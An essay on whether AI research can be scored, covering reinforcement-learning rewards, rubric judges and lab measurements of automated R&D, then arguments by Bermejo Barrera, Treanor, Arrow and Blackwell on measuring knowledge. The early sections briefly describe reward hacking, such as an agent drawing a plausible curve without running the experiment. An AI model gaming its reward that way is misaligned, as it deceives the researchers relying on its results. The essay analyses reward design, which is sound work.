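# If knowledge cannot be quantified, can AI research be scored?

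## How AI systems that do research are rewarded and scored

AI companies and academic groups now train language models to do research. Much of this training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model's work receives a numerical score and the model is adjusted to produce more of the kind of work that scores higher. The research output of such a model is anything it produces to add to knowledge, such as an idea, a proof, an experiment or a paper.

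Suppose a model writes two correct papers. One closes a small gap in a well-known result. The other introduces a clumsy new technique that may prove useless, or may be what everybody uses in ten years. The training algorithm takes a number for each paper, say 0.7 and 0.6, so it can't use the judgment that both are good in different ways. After training, the model will write more papers like the one that got 0.7. A person or program has to supply those numbers, and it is not obvious what they would measure.

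Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, call a reward signal for science in general "hard, if not impossible, to define", but they still reduce their own system's work to a single number because that is convenient for training. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, proposes five dimensions for evaluating such systems: novelty, validity, impact, reliability and provenance (roughly, whether a reader can trace a claim back to its evidence). Two papers might be equally valid but differ on the other four. The usual training algorithms need a single number, so someone has to combine the five dimensions.

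### Four uses of a score

A score is any number that a person or a program attaches to a research output, and people put scores to four uses.

A score can be used to train a model. In that case it is called the reward, and the training algorithm uses it to change the model. A score can also be used to choose among outputs. The system produces many candidates and keeps the best, and the model doesn't have to change. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, works this way. It writes many variants of a program, runs each against an automatic test, and builds on the ones that do well.

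Scores are also used to evaluate what an AI system can do. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's results by rerunning the analysis with the original code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Evaluators can also use pairwise comparison, which records which of two outputs is better but not by how much. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment of this kind, in which Anthropic tested whether its model Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. The article says the share of cases in which Claude "matched the human's judgment" rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Matching a researcher's judgment is a weaker result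 than picking a better step, so the figure is hard to interpret without the exact scoring rule.

The remaining use is deciding payment or budget. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Soni, Reuters, 2026) reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. Anthropic had to decide how to classify work that advanced safety and capability equally, and counted it as capability. Payment often doesn't depend on quality. Falck and colleagues paid experts £150 per task to rank their system's work, with bonuses of £125 after the fifth and eighth tasks. Pay depended on the number of tasks finished, so nobody had to put a price on a good ranking.

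These uses require different things of a score, so an objection can be serious for one and barely matter for another. The objection that nobody can say what a proof is worth in pounds bears directly on payment, but it hardly matters to a lab that has eight attempted proofs of the same theorem and a program that checks which are valid. Reward hacking, in which a system finds ways to raise its score without producing what the score was supposed to stand for, is a serious worry in training, where the algorithm adjusts the system thousands of times to raise the same score. It is a smaller worry for a test that a finished model takes once.

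Random error matters most when a decision depends on a single paper, such as whether a researcher gets a grant, because the errors have no chance to average out. A judge who is often wrong about single papers may still find out which of two systems is better after grading a few hundred papers from each, provided the mistakes don't favor one system.

### How a reward changes a model

Falck and colleagues trained Faraday, a fairly small language model that can run commands on a computer and hand programming work to a much larger model. For each task, it receives a published paper with one results figure blacked out. It has an hour and a seventh of a graphics processor to rerun the experiment behind the figure and produce its own version. If the original experiment is too big for an hour, Faraday's instructions are to run the most faithful small version of it.

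During training, the model first attempts the same task several times. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ. One might run a sensible small experiment, another might run out of time, and another might skip the experiment and draw a plausible curve. Next, a judge scores each attempt. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine how likely it is to produce each word, so that the steps in the higher-scoring attempts become more likely and the steps in the lower-scoring ones less likely. The process then repeats with other tasks.

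Falck and colleagues used a modified version of an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each attempt with the others at the same task. If the attempts receive rewards r₁, r₂, and so on, the standard form of GRPO computes for each one

advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and uses this "advantage" to decide how hard to push. Say four attempts score 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.12, so the advantages come to roughly +1.6, 0, −0.8 and −0.8. The algorithm reinforces the first attempt and discourages the last two. The second has no pull either way, decent as it may have been, because it was merely average for its group.

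An hour of research involves many actions, and a single final score does not show which of them led to it. The judge in this experiment therefore also assigned a weight to each turn of an attempt, and training used these weights to divide the credit among the turns.

Other versions of the loop are cruder. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a method for training models on free-form text and code, scores each output 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, then makes the passing outputs more likely relative to the failing ones. In all these versions, the algorithm receives only the reward and not the research itself, so whatever the reward leaves out has no influence on what the model learns.

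### Where the numbers come from

The most dependable source of rewards and scores is a verifier, a procedure that checks an output mechanically. The standard example in research is a proof checker, which accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows the rules. AlphaEvolve's automatic tests check programs in a similar way. Falck and colleagues grant that this approach works very well when improving the score on an existing benchmark happens to require a new and valuable insight. They don't use it themselves because they think such systems' discoveries tend not to apply to other problems, and because people have to build each benchmark by hand. *AutoResearch AI* surveys existing systems and concludes that autonomous research is more credible in disciplines where a machine can run and check the results quickly, and less credible where a claim depends on laboratory work,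 slow confirmation or mixed kinds of evidence.

Where no verifier exists, a lab can train a reward model, which learns to predict which outputs judges would prefer. Its predictions then serve as the reward. Falck and colleagues collected 117 rankings of replication attempts from 20 people who held or were working toward doctorates. A reward model could in principle learn from these rankings, but 117 is very few for that purpose, and the researchers used them to test their judge instead. Wu and colleagues point out that a reward model is only as good as the preferences it learned from. Its predictions can go wrong without warning once training leads the system to write things unlike anything the judges saw.

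Their experiment gives some idea of the size of the problem, though it concerns short biographies and not research. They trained one 8-billion-parameter model in several ways and measured what fraction of the facts in its eight-sentence biographies were correct. Before training, the fraction was 0.653. Training on a reward model's scores raised it to 0.723. Training on checks of every fact against Wikipedia raised it to 0.867 and took about 439,000 checks. Their own method, in which a second model picks out a fact that is probably wrong and the checker looks only at that one, reached 0.889 with about 77,000 checks. The comparison somewhat favors the checking methods, since the same checker supplied their reward and graded the results. Even so, the reward model's gain was less than a third of either checking method's.

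A rubric is a written list of criteria that a human or a model uses to grade an output. Faraday was trained using rubrics. A language model wrote a specific rubric for each task, with five headings: how closely the new figure resembles the original, how well the work supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether it acted with scientific integrity. Another model, the judge, then examined the agent's code and records for ten minutes and could rerun the code. It scored each heading between 0 and 1, and the overall score was the average. During training, the judge graded each attempt three times to even out inconsistency in its scores.

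The averaging is a decision about science, even though it looks like bookkeeping. An attempt with full marks on four headings and zero for integrity gets 0.8. An honest attempt that earns 0.7 on every heading gets 0.7, and so the algorithm would favour the cheat. Wu and colleagues start from a stricter rule, under which an output counts as correct only if it satisfies every criterion:

reward = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ, where each R is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure

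If a single failure reduces the whole score to zero, a cheat can't score well, but neither can a brilliant paper with one wrong number in an appendix. The criteria alone don't determine how they should be combined. Wu and colleagues ask, in a programming example, whether handling even numbers correctly should count for more than handling primes, and they observe that the best way to combine criteria often changes from one task to the next.

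All of these are, to some degree, proxies, meaning measurable quantities that people use in place of the thing they care about. The plainest example in research is the amount of code written. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, notes that this does not mean eight times the research, since coding is only part of the job. If each line is as good as the old ones, he finds under standard economic assumptions that coding agents more than double a researcher's total output in every model he tries. The amount of code is therefore some evidence of research output, though a good deal weaker than the eightfold figure suggests, and the estimate depends on an assumption about quality that a line count cannot test. A proof checker's verdict can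 also be a proxy for a mathematician who cares about important theorems, because it settles only whether the proof is valid.

A held-out test guards against a misleading score by evaluating a system on data or tasks it could not use while improving that score. Falck and colleagues trained Faraday on 242 tasks from machine learning papers and held out 68 tasks from papers that apply AI to the sciences. Faraday beat two leading commercial models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 73% of tasks of the kind it had trained on and on 60% of the held-out ones. The drop is expected, and the remaining lead suggests that Faraday learned something more general than how to do its training tasks. But the same sort of rubric-based judge that had supplied the reward also graded both sets, so a habit that raises this judge's scores without improving the science would look like success on both. The human experts,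 who are the better safeguard here, also rated Faraday as stronger on attempts where the judge had given it the advantage.

### Scoring a company's research

The same difficulties arise at a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, uses ratings by Anthropic's own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March according to Soni. Soni adds that Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it.

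This estimate is a score of research. To say that an AI led 26% of the work, someone has to divide the work into parts, decide how much each part counts, and judge who led it. Soni traces the scale to Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI. Epoch AI broke the research of a frontier AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. It drew up the list from the literature and brainstorming, and asked readers to report tasks it had described wrongly or missed. A different list, or different weights on the same list, could give a different percentage for the same month. The increase is probably more reliable than either percentage alone, because many errors would affect both figures alike if the same list and the same kind of rater were used at both dates.

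METR, an outside group, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 measuring the effect of AI on Anthropic's research, and its estimates also varied widely. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. But depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, the estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 times, which is very little change, to 2.9 times, which would fit a year's progress into about four months. It drops to 1.4 times when the calculation includes models from other labs. Readers cannot easily judge which estimate is right because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence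 that METR had found most informative.

Labs already score research when they train a model, when they pick its best attempt, and when they report how much of their own work it does. According to a 2006 argument against pricing university research, research cannot be scored properly because knowledge has no unit, and so no equivalent in money or any other number. Does that argument also apply to the number that a training algorithm receives for a paper?

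## The argument that knowledge cannot be counted or priced

José Carlos Bermejo Barrera, a professor of ancient history at the University of Santiago de Compostela in Spain, made the 2006 argument in response to ministries and university managers, who had begun to assess research roughly as a company assesses a product, by its cost and return. They handed out money and posts on that basis. He thought this was harmful. He also thought it was impossible, because knowledge, unlike money, has no quantity, so no rule can match one to the other.

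The complaint began as a political one. In *Saber, poder y dinero* ("Knowledge, Power and Money"), Bermejo Barrera (2004) objected that efficacy, profitability and power had become the standards for judging science. Drug companies that follow these standards, for instance, put more research into expensive statins than into cheap antibiotics. He asked for some research to be exempt from the standards. The 2006 argument goes further, because if knowledge has no quantity, even a fair-minded assessor with no interest in profit would fail to measure it.

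### The theses

The argument depends mostly on the eighth of the ten theses, which defines human knowledge as a "not numerable set of statements". This looks like a literal translation of *no numerable*, the Spanish term for what mathematicians writing in English call an uncountable set, one too large to fit even on an endless list. Bermejo Barrera thinks knowledge is uncountable because statements are linked to other statements at several levels, because no discipline is complete (he cites Gödel's incompleteness theorem), and because the links multiply as knowledge grows. Since money is countable, he concludes that nobody can establish a correlation between knowledge and money.

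In Thesis 7, he argues that economic assessment is partial even in business. It works when someone designing a production process has to estimate the costs and likely profit. Whether the product then sells depends on tastes, fashions and politics, which the business owner has to guess at beforehand. An observer looking back is in a better position to judge. Research assessors, he thinks, imitate the business owner without noticing that they have taken on the same limits.

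Thesis 10, which he states in order to reject, is that political and administrative assessment can give an account of the value and development of scientific knowledge. He grants that assessors can judge whether research will lead to a profitable product, or how well a machine works. For knowledge that leads to neither a product nor a machine, they use the number and cost of projects, publications, posts in learned societies and conference appearances. He calls it nonsense to count projects when nobody has measured how much knowledge each one produced, and adds that the honors on a CV "cannot be summed".

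His set theory is wrong, but his claims about assessors do not depend on it.

### Counting statements

A set is countable if its members can be arranged in a list, possibly an endless one, in which each member has a definite position. The whole numbers are countable, but the decimals between 0 and 1 are not, because any list of them is incomplete. Given such a list, we can construct a new decimal using only 4s and 5s, choosing its first digit to differ from the first digit of the first number on the list, its second digit to differ from the second digit of the second number, and so on. The new decimal differs from every number on the list in at least one place, so the list does not include it.

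The set of all possible statements is countable, which means that they can be numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. A statement is a finite string of characters from a finite alphabet. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27 strings of one character, 729 of two, 19,683 of three, and a finite number of every other length. Listing the strings from shortest to longest, and alphabetically within each length, gives every possible statement a numbered place. Most of the strings are gibberish, but removing them can't make the list longer. The set of statements that people have actually written down is finite.

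There are more truths than sentences, because each of the uncountably many decimals has properties of its own and no language with a finite alphabet has a name for every one of them. A defender of Thesis 8 might cite this fact, but it doesn't support the thesis, which is about statements. It would also be strange to blame a funding agency for failing to price truths that no one can express.

Counting the links between statements doesn't make knowledge uncountable either. A thousand statements form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. If every possible group of statements counts as a link, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups, a number with 302 digits but still finite. Even an endless list of statements has only countably many pairs, triples and other finite groups. The set of groups becomes uncountable only if it includes arbitrary groups of infinitely many statements, and no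 scientific theory requires anyone to connect infinitely many statements picked without a rule.

Bermejo Barrera is right that adding statements multiplies the links between them. Going from 1,000 statements to 2,000 raises the number of pairs to 1,999,000, about four times as many. This suggests that a new result's usefulness depends on the existing knowledge it can be combined with, but it doesn't affect whether anyone can count the results.

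### Gödel's theorem

Kurt Gödel's theorem, published in 1931, is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving further statements, all precise enough that a machine could check every step. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if it proves at least one of the two for every statement in its language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that no consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is complete.

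The theorem limits what a particular system can prove. A statement that one system can't prove is always provable in another, if only because someone can add it as an axiom. The theorem also does not affect proof checkers, which only test proofs that somebody has already written. Nor does it apply to every discipline. The encyclopedia entry describes theories that are complete, including Alfred Tarski's versions of Euclidean geometry and of arithmetic with real numbers. Zoology and ancient history are not formal systems, so they are incomplete only in the everyday sense that there is more to find out.

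Gödel's own proof of incompleteness requires the statements of a formal system to be countable, because it begins by giving each statement its own whole number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* describes the procedure as purely mechanical. Each symbol receives a number, and arithmetic then combines the numbers of the symbols in a formula into one. A common way to do this uses prime numbers. If the symbol 0 has the number 1 and the symbol = has the number 2, the formula 0 = 0 corresponds to the sequence 1, 2, 1, and its code is 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Since 90 breaks down into primes in only one way, anyone can recover the formula from the code.

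The code 90 is only a label for 0 = 0. It doesn't measure the formula's worth, and a larger code doesn't make a formula more important. So the countability of statements refutes Thesis 8 but doesn't show that anyone can score research.

### Measuring without counting

Even if knowledge were an uncountable set, the conclusion about money would not follow. A one-meter line and a two-meter line both contain uncountably many points. The two sets of points are even the same size, because doubling every position on the short line matches each of its points with exactly one point on the long line. The lines still differ in length because length is a measure, a rule that assigns a number to a whole stretch without counting what is in it. People price land by the hectare in the same way, without counting the points in a field.

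A correlation also does not require a separate number for every item. A kitchen scale that shows whole grams gives the same reading for many slightly different weights and is still useful. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave reasons to doubt that markets price knowledge well, but those reasons do not depend on the size of sets.

Whether knowledge can be measured depends on whether it has anything like length. Length can be measured partly because its unit, the meter, is the same on every line, and partly because lengths add up, so the total length of two pieces laid end to end is the sum of their lengths. Bermejo Barrera denies that knowledge has either property in his better arguments, which don't rely on infinity.

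### An article as a unit

In *The Weakness of the Scientific Assessments*, a companion to the 2006 argument, Bermejo Barrera attacks six assumptions behind research assessment. One is that a publication can serve as the unit of measurement. He replies that an article is a "rhetorical unit", meaning whatever the conventions of a field put into one publication, with an impersonal style, data in the expected format and references to the accepted literature. One article might contain a new theory and another a single measurement, so counting articles shows little about what they contain.

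He also thinks there is nothing better to count. He describes a science as a system of connected propositions rather than a collection of separate principles that someone could number, and one theory may depend on another, as genetics does on biochemistry. Fields also differ too much to share a unit. A zoologist classifying species and a physicist working on superstrings have almost no methods in common, and chemists publish far more articles than mathematicians.

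The philosopher Nick Treanor makes a more careful case against counting in *The Measure of Knowledge* (2013). He argues that knowing more than someone else does not mean having more pieces of knowledge, though that is the natural answer. If there are infinitely many truths, everyone is ignorant of infinitely many of them, so by a simple count an adult is exactly as ignorant as she was at ten. She obviously isn't, so the amount of ignorance must be something other than a count. This argument needs only a countable infinity of truths, and it comes much closer to the intended point of Thesis 8.

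Even if a person's knowledge, unlike her ignorance, is finite, counting it requires someone to decide where one belief stops and the next begins. Treanor borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Williams, who believes that his dog is in the garden. Does Williams also believe that it is not in the house, the basement or Siberia, or are these all part of the original belief? Holists about belief think the problem goes deeper, because nobody can believe that higher education deserves public funding without believing a good deal else about education, funding and what it is to deserve something. If they are right, beliefs are held only in groups, and the idea of exactly one belief may not make sense. Treanor leaves that question open.

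He argues that knowledge can still be measured, using similarity. He is also writing about how much a person knows, which differs from how much a paper is worth, since a paper can add very few truths and still be important. But if nobody can count one person's beliefs, it is hard to see how an assessor could count the pieces of knowledge in a journal.

One way to count knowledge without counting beliefs is to fix a question and count the possible answers that an inquiry has ruled out. Suppose medical researchers want to know which of three genes contribute to a disease. Each gene either does or doesn't, so there are eight possible answers. An experiment that shows that one particular gene doesn't contribute eliminates four of them. An experiment that shows only that at least one of the three contributes eliminates one. For this question, an eliminated answer is a good unit. But four answers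 eliminated in genetics are not equal to four in number theory, and in a young field nobody can list the possible answers in advance. So the claim that knowledge has no unit is most defensible as a claim about comparisons across questions and fields.

### Parts and wholes

The links between statements, which did nothing for Thesis 8, do cause trouble for addition. If v stands for the value of a result, values add up only if

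v(A and B) = v(A) + v(B)

for any two results A and B. Suppose that A and B are lemmas (intermediate steps in a proof) that together prove an important theorem and have no other use. Each is worth little without the other, and the pair is worth a lot. Now suppose instead that A and B are the same discovery by two groups in the same month. The second paper gives some reassurance that the first is right, but the two are not worth twice as much as one.

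This makes it risky to score papers one at a time and add up the scores, as an assessor does when totaling a researcher's publications. It doesn't rule out putting a number on the whole, since a pair of shoes has a price even though a single left shoe is nearly worthless.

Bermejo Barrera limits the objection more than his conclusions suggest. He distinguishes cumulative growth within an accepted theory, which he says "could be quantifiable", from scientific revolutions, in the sense of the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, which reorganize a whole field. Revolutions are rare, and he agrees with Kuhn that most science is cumulative. His account therefore implies that some measure might work for most research, but would fail for the few results that change how research is counted.

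### Citations and the h-index

Assessors who want to judge quality as well as quantity often use citations. Bermejo Barrera sees a citation as an act of recognition in which one member of a scientific community grants authority to another. It is evidence about the community and only indirectly, if at all, about the knowledge.

Bermejo Barrera's main example is the h-index, which Ricardo García, a research professor in microelectronics, had praised in the newspaper *El País* in December 2005. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. If a researcher's five papers have 50, 10, 5, 4 and 1 citations, the h-index is 4, because four papers have at least four citations but only three have at least five. Bermejo Barrera quotes a correct definition, but then restates it as the number of papers with at least as many citations as the author's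 average. In this example the average is 14 and only one paper reaches it, so his version gives 1 instead of 4. His mockery of the formula as "mathematical pomposity" is therefore partly aimed at one that García did not propose.

The mistake doesn't affect his underlying objection. He compares the index to a theorem that the most important brick in a house is the one touching the most others. Four papers with four citations each give an h-index of 4, as do four papers with a thousand citations each, and anyone can calculate it without reading the papers. García had also pointed to a correlation between the index and Nobel Prizes, but Bermejo Barrera answers that an institution awards the prize through a social and political process. If he is right, the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows only that two kinds of recognition agree.

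He has other complaints about citations, some stronger than others. One is that some citations are hostile. Martin Bernal's *Black Athena*, which argued for an African origin of Greek culture, drew more than two hundred reviews, most of them negative, and in a plain count these make the book look like a success. He also points out that ten citations mean more in a field with 100 articles a year than in one with 10,000, so he suggests dividing by the number of works in the field, which gives 0.1 in the first case and 0.001 in the second. This correction is sensible, though odd from someone who thinks the whole exercise is misguided, and he says himself that it isn't the important point.

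His more interesting argument is what he calls the fundamental paradox of scientific evaluation. Researchers cite an important article heavily at first, then stop citing it and just use the author's name, as with Maxwell's equations. Eventually they drop the name too, because everyone treats the discovery as a plain fact. The greatest contributions therefore end up with no citations. This is true of a few results over many decades. But it gives little reason to think that an uncited paper from two years ago is a classic, and assessors and developers training models to predict citations mostly deal with recent papers.

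Bermejo Barrera's conclusion that assessors value only external signs and never the contents is too strong. A referee who works through a derivation and finds an error has assessed its contents. His own account of expertise allows for this, because he accepts that scientists speak with authority about the objects of their own field. His evidence fits a narrower claim, that assessors rely on external signs when they compare work across fields or don't read it.

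He kept returning to the subject. *En contra del discurso hegemónico académico y cienciométrico* (Sanmartín, 2016), a review of one of his later books, reports that he came to call the system "papernomics". By then he was also arguing that work that breaks with a field's basic ideas is almost impossible to publish, while papers that add trivial data are easily published. If he is right, the signs misdescribe research and also change which research people do.

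### Predicting success

Bermejo Barrera argues that nobody can predict which theories will succeed. He says astronomers can predict an eclipse because eclipses are part of what astronomy studies, but they do not study astronomy itself in that way, and there is no agreed science of science. The argument is poor as it stands, because people do collect statistics about science, and a forecast can be useful without an agreed theory behind it.

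A better reason for the same conclusion is that the later value of a result often depends on a theory that does not exist yet. To know how the result will be used in that theory, an assessor would already need to have worked out a good part of it. Bermejo Barrera comes close to this argument when he points out that researchers can plan a project only within an established theory. They can plan the next measurement, but not the idea that will change how people interpret it.

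He also notes that assessors tend to assume that an article stays useful for five years. He knows of no historical study that supports this figure, and suspects that people like it because five is half of ten. He adds that if results did become obsolete that quickly, so would the criteria that planners had used to choose the next round of research.

Unpredictability, like a judge's random errors, matters less when averaging over many papers than when scoring one. Bermejo Barrera accepts statistical predictions elsewhere, such as a physician's estimate of a patient's chance of dying. But averaging helps less if a few papers account for most of the value, because the average then depends on papers that nobody can identify in advance.

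### The four claims

Without the set theory, the argument comes down to four claims, each of which threatens a different kind of score:

1. Knowledge has no unit. If this is right, no one can set a price per piece of knowledge, or say that a result in one field contains twice as much as a result in another.
2. The value of knowledge does not add up from its parts. This would undermine any total that someone reaches by scoring papers separately.
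3. Nobody can foresee the later uses of a piece of knowledge. Here the difficulty is with early scores, and it is worst for the most original work.
4. Assessors see outward signs of knowledge instead of its content. That would make a score misleading even when the thing it is supposed to measure is perfectly definite.

None of the four rules out a ranking, and Bermejo Barrera doesn't want to. He allows that people can assess knowledge "as more or lesser", and writes that values form a hierarchy although they have no quantities. He also accepts that some evaluation is necessary, because no state can fund everything.

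Things can be ranked by a property that doesn't come in amounts. Treanor gives the example of hardness. One object is harder than another if it can scratch the other but can't be scratched by it. That is enough to rank objects by hardness, even if there is no further fact about how much hardness each contains. Knowledge may be similar. It seems part of the idea of knowledge, as Treanor puts it in a later essay, that "one can have more and less of it".

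It is still hard to say whether a specialist in topology knows more about mathematics than a specialist in set theory. Treanor doubts that such cases are truly incomparable. Someone who has picked up a little topology clearly knows less about topology than the set theorist knows about set theory, so people can compare knowledge across the two subjects when the gap is wide. He thinks the question about the two specialists seems unanswerable only because the description of them leaves out too much.

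A ranking supports fewer conclusions than a quantity does. If one research system wrote the best and worst of four papers and another wrote the two in between, the ranking alone doesn't show which system is better on average. If the papers score 4, 3, 2 and 1, both systems average 2.5. If they score 10, 3, 2 and 1, the first system averages 5.5 and the second 2.5. If they score 4, 3.5, 3 and 1, the first averages 2.5 and the second 3.25. All three sets of scores fit the same ranking. Someone who grants only "more or lesser" can still choose the better of two papers. But GRPO, the training algorithm behind Faraday, subtracts a group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and that average depends on the sizes of the gaps.

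## What a price for knowledge can and cannot measure

Prices would measure how much better one result is than another, which a ranking does not. If one proof were worth $10,000 and another $8,000, a training algorithm could use the $2,000 difference. Bermejo Barrera thought such prices were impossible because he believed knowledge could not be counted. Economists have better reasons for doubting that markets price knowledge well, and those reasons don't rule out prices in some situations.

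### Arrow's paradox

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treats invention as the production of knowledge. He thinks a competitive market would invest too little in it because knowledge is indivisible, hard to own and uncertain.

A bakery that doubles its output needs twice as much flour, but it can keep using the same recipe. Another bakery can use that recipe too, at almost no extra cost. The National Academies' *Economic Perspectives on Public Support for Research* quotes Thomas Jefferson on this point, "he who lights his taper at mine receives light without darkening me". The most efficient price for an existing recipe is therefore about zero, since any higher price keeps out bakers who could have used it at nobody's expense. But at a price of zero, nobody earns anything by developing recipes.

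Knowledge is hard to own because a buyer can copy and resell it, employees take it with them when they change jobs, and using it in a product tends to reveal it. Patents help only in part. Arrow imagines that tests show a certain metal resists high heat. Under a complete patent system, everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance would pay, as would every inventor who tests related metals because of the discovery and everyone who benefits from what those inventors find. Actual patent laws stop far short of this.

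Nobody can predict the output of research from the inputs. Companies insure their warehouses, but insurance against failed research would weaken the incentive to succeed. A large company can insure itself by running many small projects, though Arrow considers this an imperfect solution.

Arrow also describes a problem on the buyer's side. Suppose a chemist offers to sell a company a cheaper way to make a dye. If she explains the method, the company no longer needs to pay for it. If she refuses, the company has to bid without knowing what it is bidding for. In Arrow's words, "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information". As the National Academies chapter points out, even if the negotiation fails, the company has learned that a reputable seller thinks such a method exists.

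Arrow mentions two ways around the paradox. If the chemist has a patent, she can explain the method and still charge for its use. If she doesn't, the company can offer the average value of similar information it has bought before. That will be too much for some methods and too little for others.

### When the lab already owns the output

Arrow's paradox is about a trade between two parties, so it does not apply when a lab's own model writes a proof. The lab can read the whole proof before deciding what it is worth, and there is no seller who could withdraw the offer or sell to a competitor.

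Customers who buy research from an AI lab can't know what an answer is worth before they see it. AI companies mostly charge by subscription or by the amount of text a model processes, so the price doesn't depend on what the answers turn out to be worth. Arrow described a similar arrangement for military research, in which the government paid a contractor's costs plus a fixed fee. He compared it to hiring a professional, who promises his best judgment rather than a specific result.

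But the paradox also assumes that a buyer who has the information knows its value. This is reasonable for the dye, because the company can work out how much it would save per ton, but much less so for a proof. Somebody first has to check the proof, which can take an expert weeks if it is long and informal. A lab that generates thousands of proofs will spend more on checking them than on writing them. Once a proof is checked, the lab knows that the theorem is true but may still have no idea what anyone will do with it. Arrow thought that the value of information for further research was "much more conjectural" than its value in production, and that people were therefore more likely to underestimate it, a problem that ownership does not solve.

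### What a test is worth

The standard way to put a sum of money on information is to ask how much it improves a decision:

value of information = expected payoff of the best choice with the information − expected payoff of the best choice without it

An expected payoff is the average payoff over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The expected payoff with the information also averages over everything the information might show, because the buyer has to decide whether to pay for it before seeing it.

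Suppose a project costs $4 million, has a 0.3 probability of success, and pays $10 million if it succeeds. A firm that starts it without knowing the outcome can expect 0.3 × 10 − 4 = −1, a loss of $1 million, so it should stay out and get zero. Now suppose a perfect test shows in advance whether the project will succeed. The firm starts only after a positive result, and its expected payoff is 0.3 × (10 − 4) = 1.8, so the test is worth $1.8 million to this firm. The test is worth nothing to a firm that cannot start the project, although it gives both firms the same information.

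Information can also be worth nothing to a firm that could act on it. Suppose the test is right only 60% of the time, for good and bad projects alike. A positive result raises the probability of success from 0.3 to about 0.39. The firm has learned something, but it needs a probability of at least 0.4 to break even. It will stay out whatever the result, so it shouldn't pay for the test.

The formula gives the test's value before anyone runs it, and the value of the actual result can be very different. With the $4 million project, a yes from the perfect test earns the firm $6 million, while a no changes nothing because the firm would have stayed out anyway. If the project cost only $2 million, the firm would start it without the test, so a yes would change nothing and a no would save $2 million. Paying researchers only for results that change a plan will therefore underpay them for good experiments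 that happened to confirm it.

### Blackwell's theorem

A test's value depends on who is deciding, but everyone can sometimes agree on which of two tests is better. The statistician David Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, called experiment A more informative than experiment B if, for every possible decision, people who see A's result can do at least as well as people who see B's. He proved that this is so whenever someone who had A's result could produce B's by adding random errors, without knowing the truth. For example, anyone can turn a test that is right 80% of the time into one that is right 60% of the time by reversing a third of its answers at random, so no one has a reason to prefer the 60% test.

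Surprisingly, the converse of the theorem also holds. If B is not a noisier version of A, then B is strictly better for some decision, as *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves. In 1951 Blackwell could prove this only for cases with two possible truths, such as success and failure. His *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gives a proof that also covers experiments with infinitely many possible outcomes.

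Many pairs of experiments are not related in this way. One example is a lenient test that passes every good project and half of the bad ones, paired with a strict test that rejects every bad project and half of the good ones. The table gives the value of five tests, in millions of dollars, to two firms. Each firm has a project that pays $10 million with probability 0.3, but one project costs $4 million and the other costs $2 million.

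| Test | $4m project | $2m project |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.80 | 1.40 |
| Right 80% of the time | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Right 60% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Lenient | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Strict | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The lenient test passes 65% of all projects, so the firm with the $4 million project can expect to gain $0.4 million by using it (0.3 × 10 − 0.65 × 4). The strict test passes only 15% of projects, all of them good, and yields $0.9 million (0.15 × (10 − 4)). This firm is mainly afraid of wasting its $4 million, so it prefers the strict test. The firm with the $2 million project has more to lose by missing a success, so it prefers the lenient one. *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) points out that if two decision-makers rank two tests in opposite order, neither test is a noisier version of the other.

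The strict test is worth more to the firm with the $4 million project, and the lenient test is worth more to the firm with the $2 million project, so giving each test a single number will mislead at least one of them. Adding up the values doesn't solve this, because the totals depend on how many firms of each kind there are. With one of each, both tests are worth $1.1 million in total. A second firm with a $4 million project would put the strict test ahead, and a second with a $2 million project would put the lenient test ahead. Whoever wants one number has to decide whose decisions count and how much. A lab faces the same problem when it combines several goals into one reward.

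The claim that knowledge has no unit can be made more exact. Dollars can measure what a test is worth to one firm with one project, but the test has no dollar value apart from a decision, and most research papers have many readers with different decisions to make.

### Two results that need each other

The dollar values of separate pieces of information also can't simply be added. Suppose a drug works only if its molecule's shape matches that of a receptor in the body. Each shape is equally likely to be left-handed or right-handed, and nobody knows which. Developing the drug costs $6 million and pays $10 million if it works. The chance of a match is one half, so developing it without knowing the shapes loses $1 million on average.

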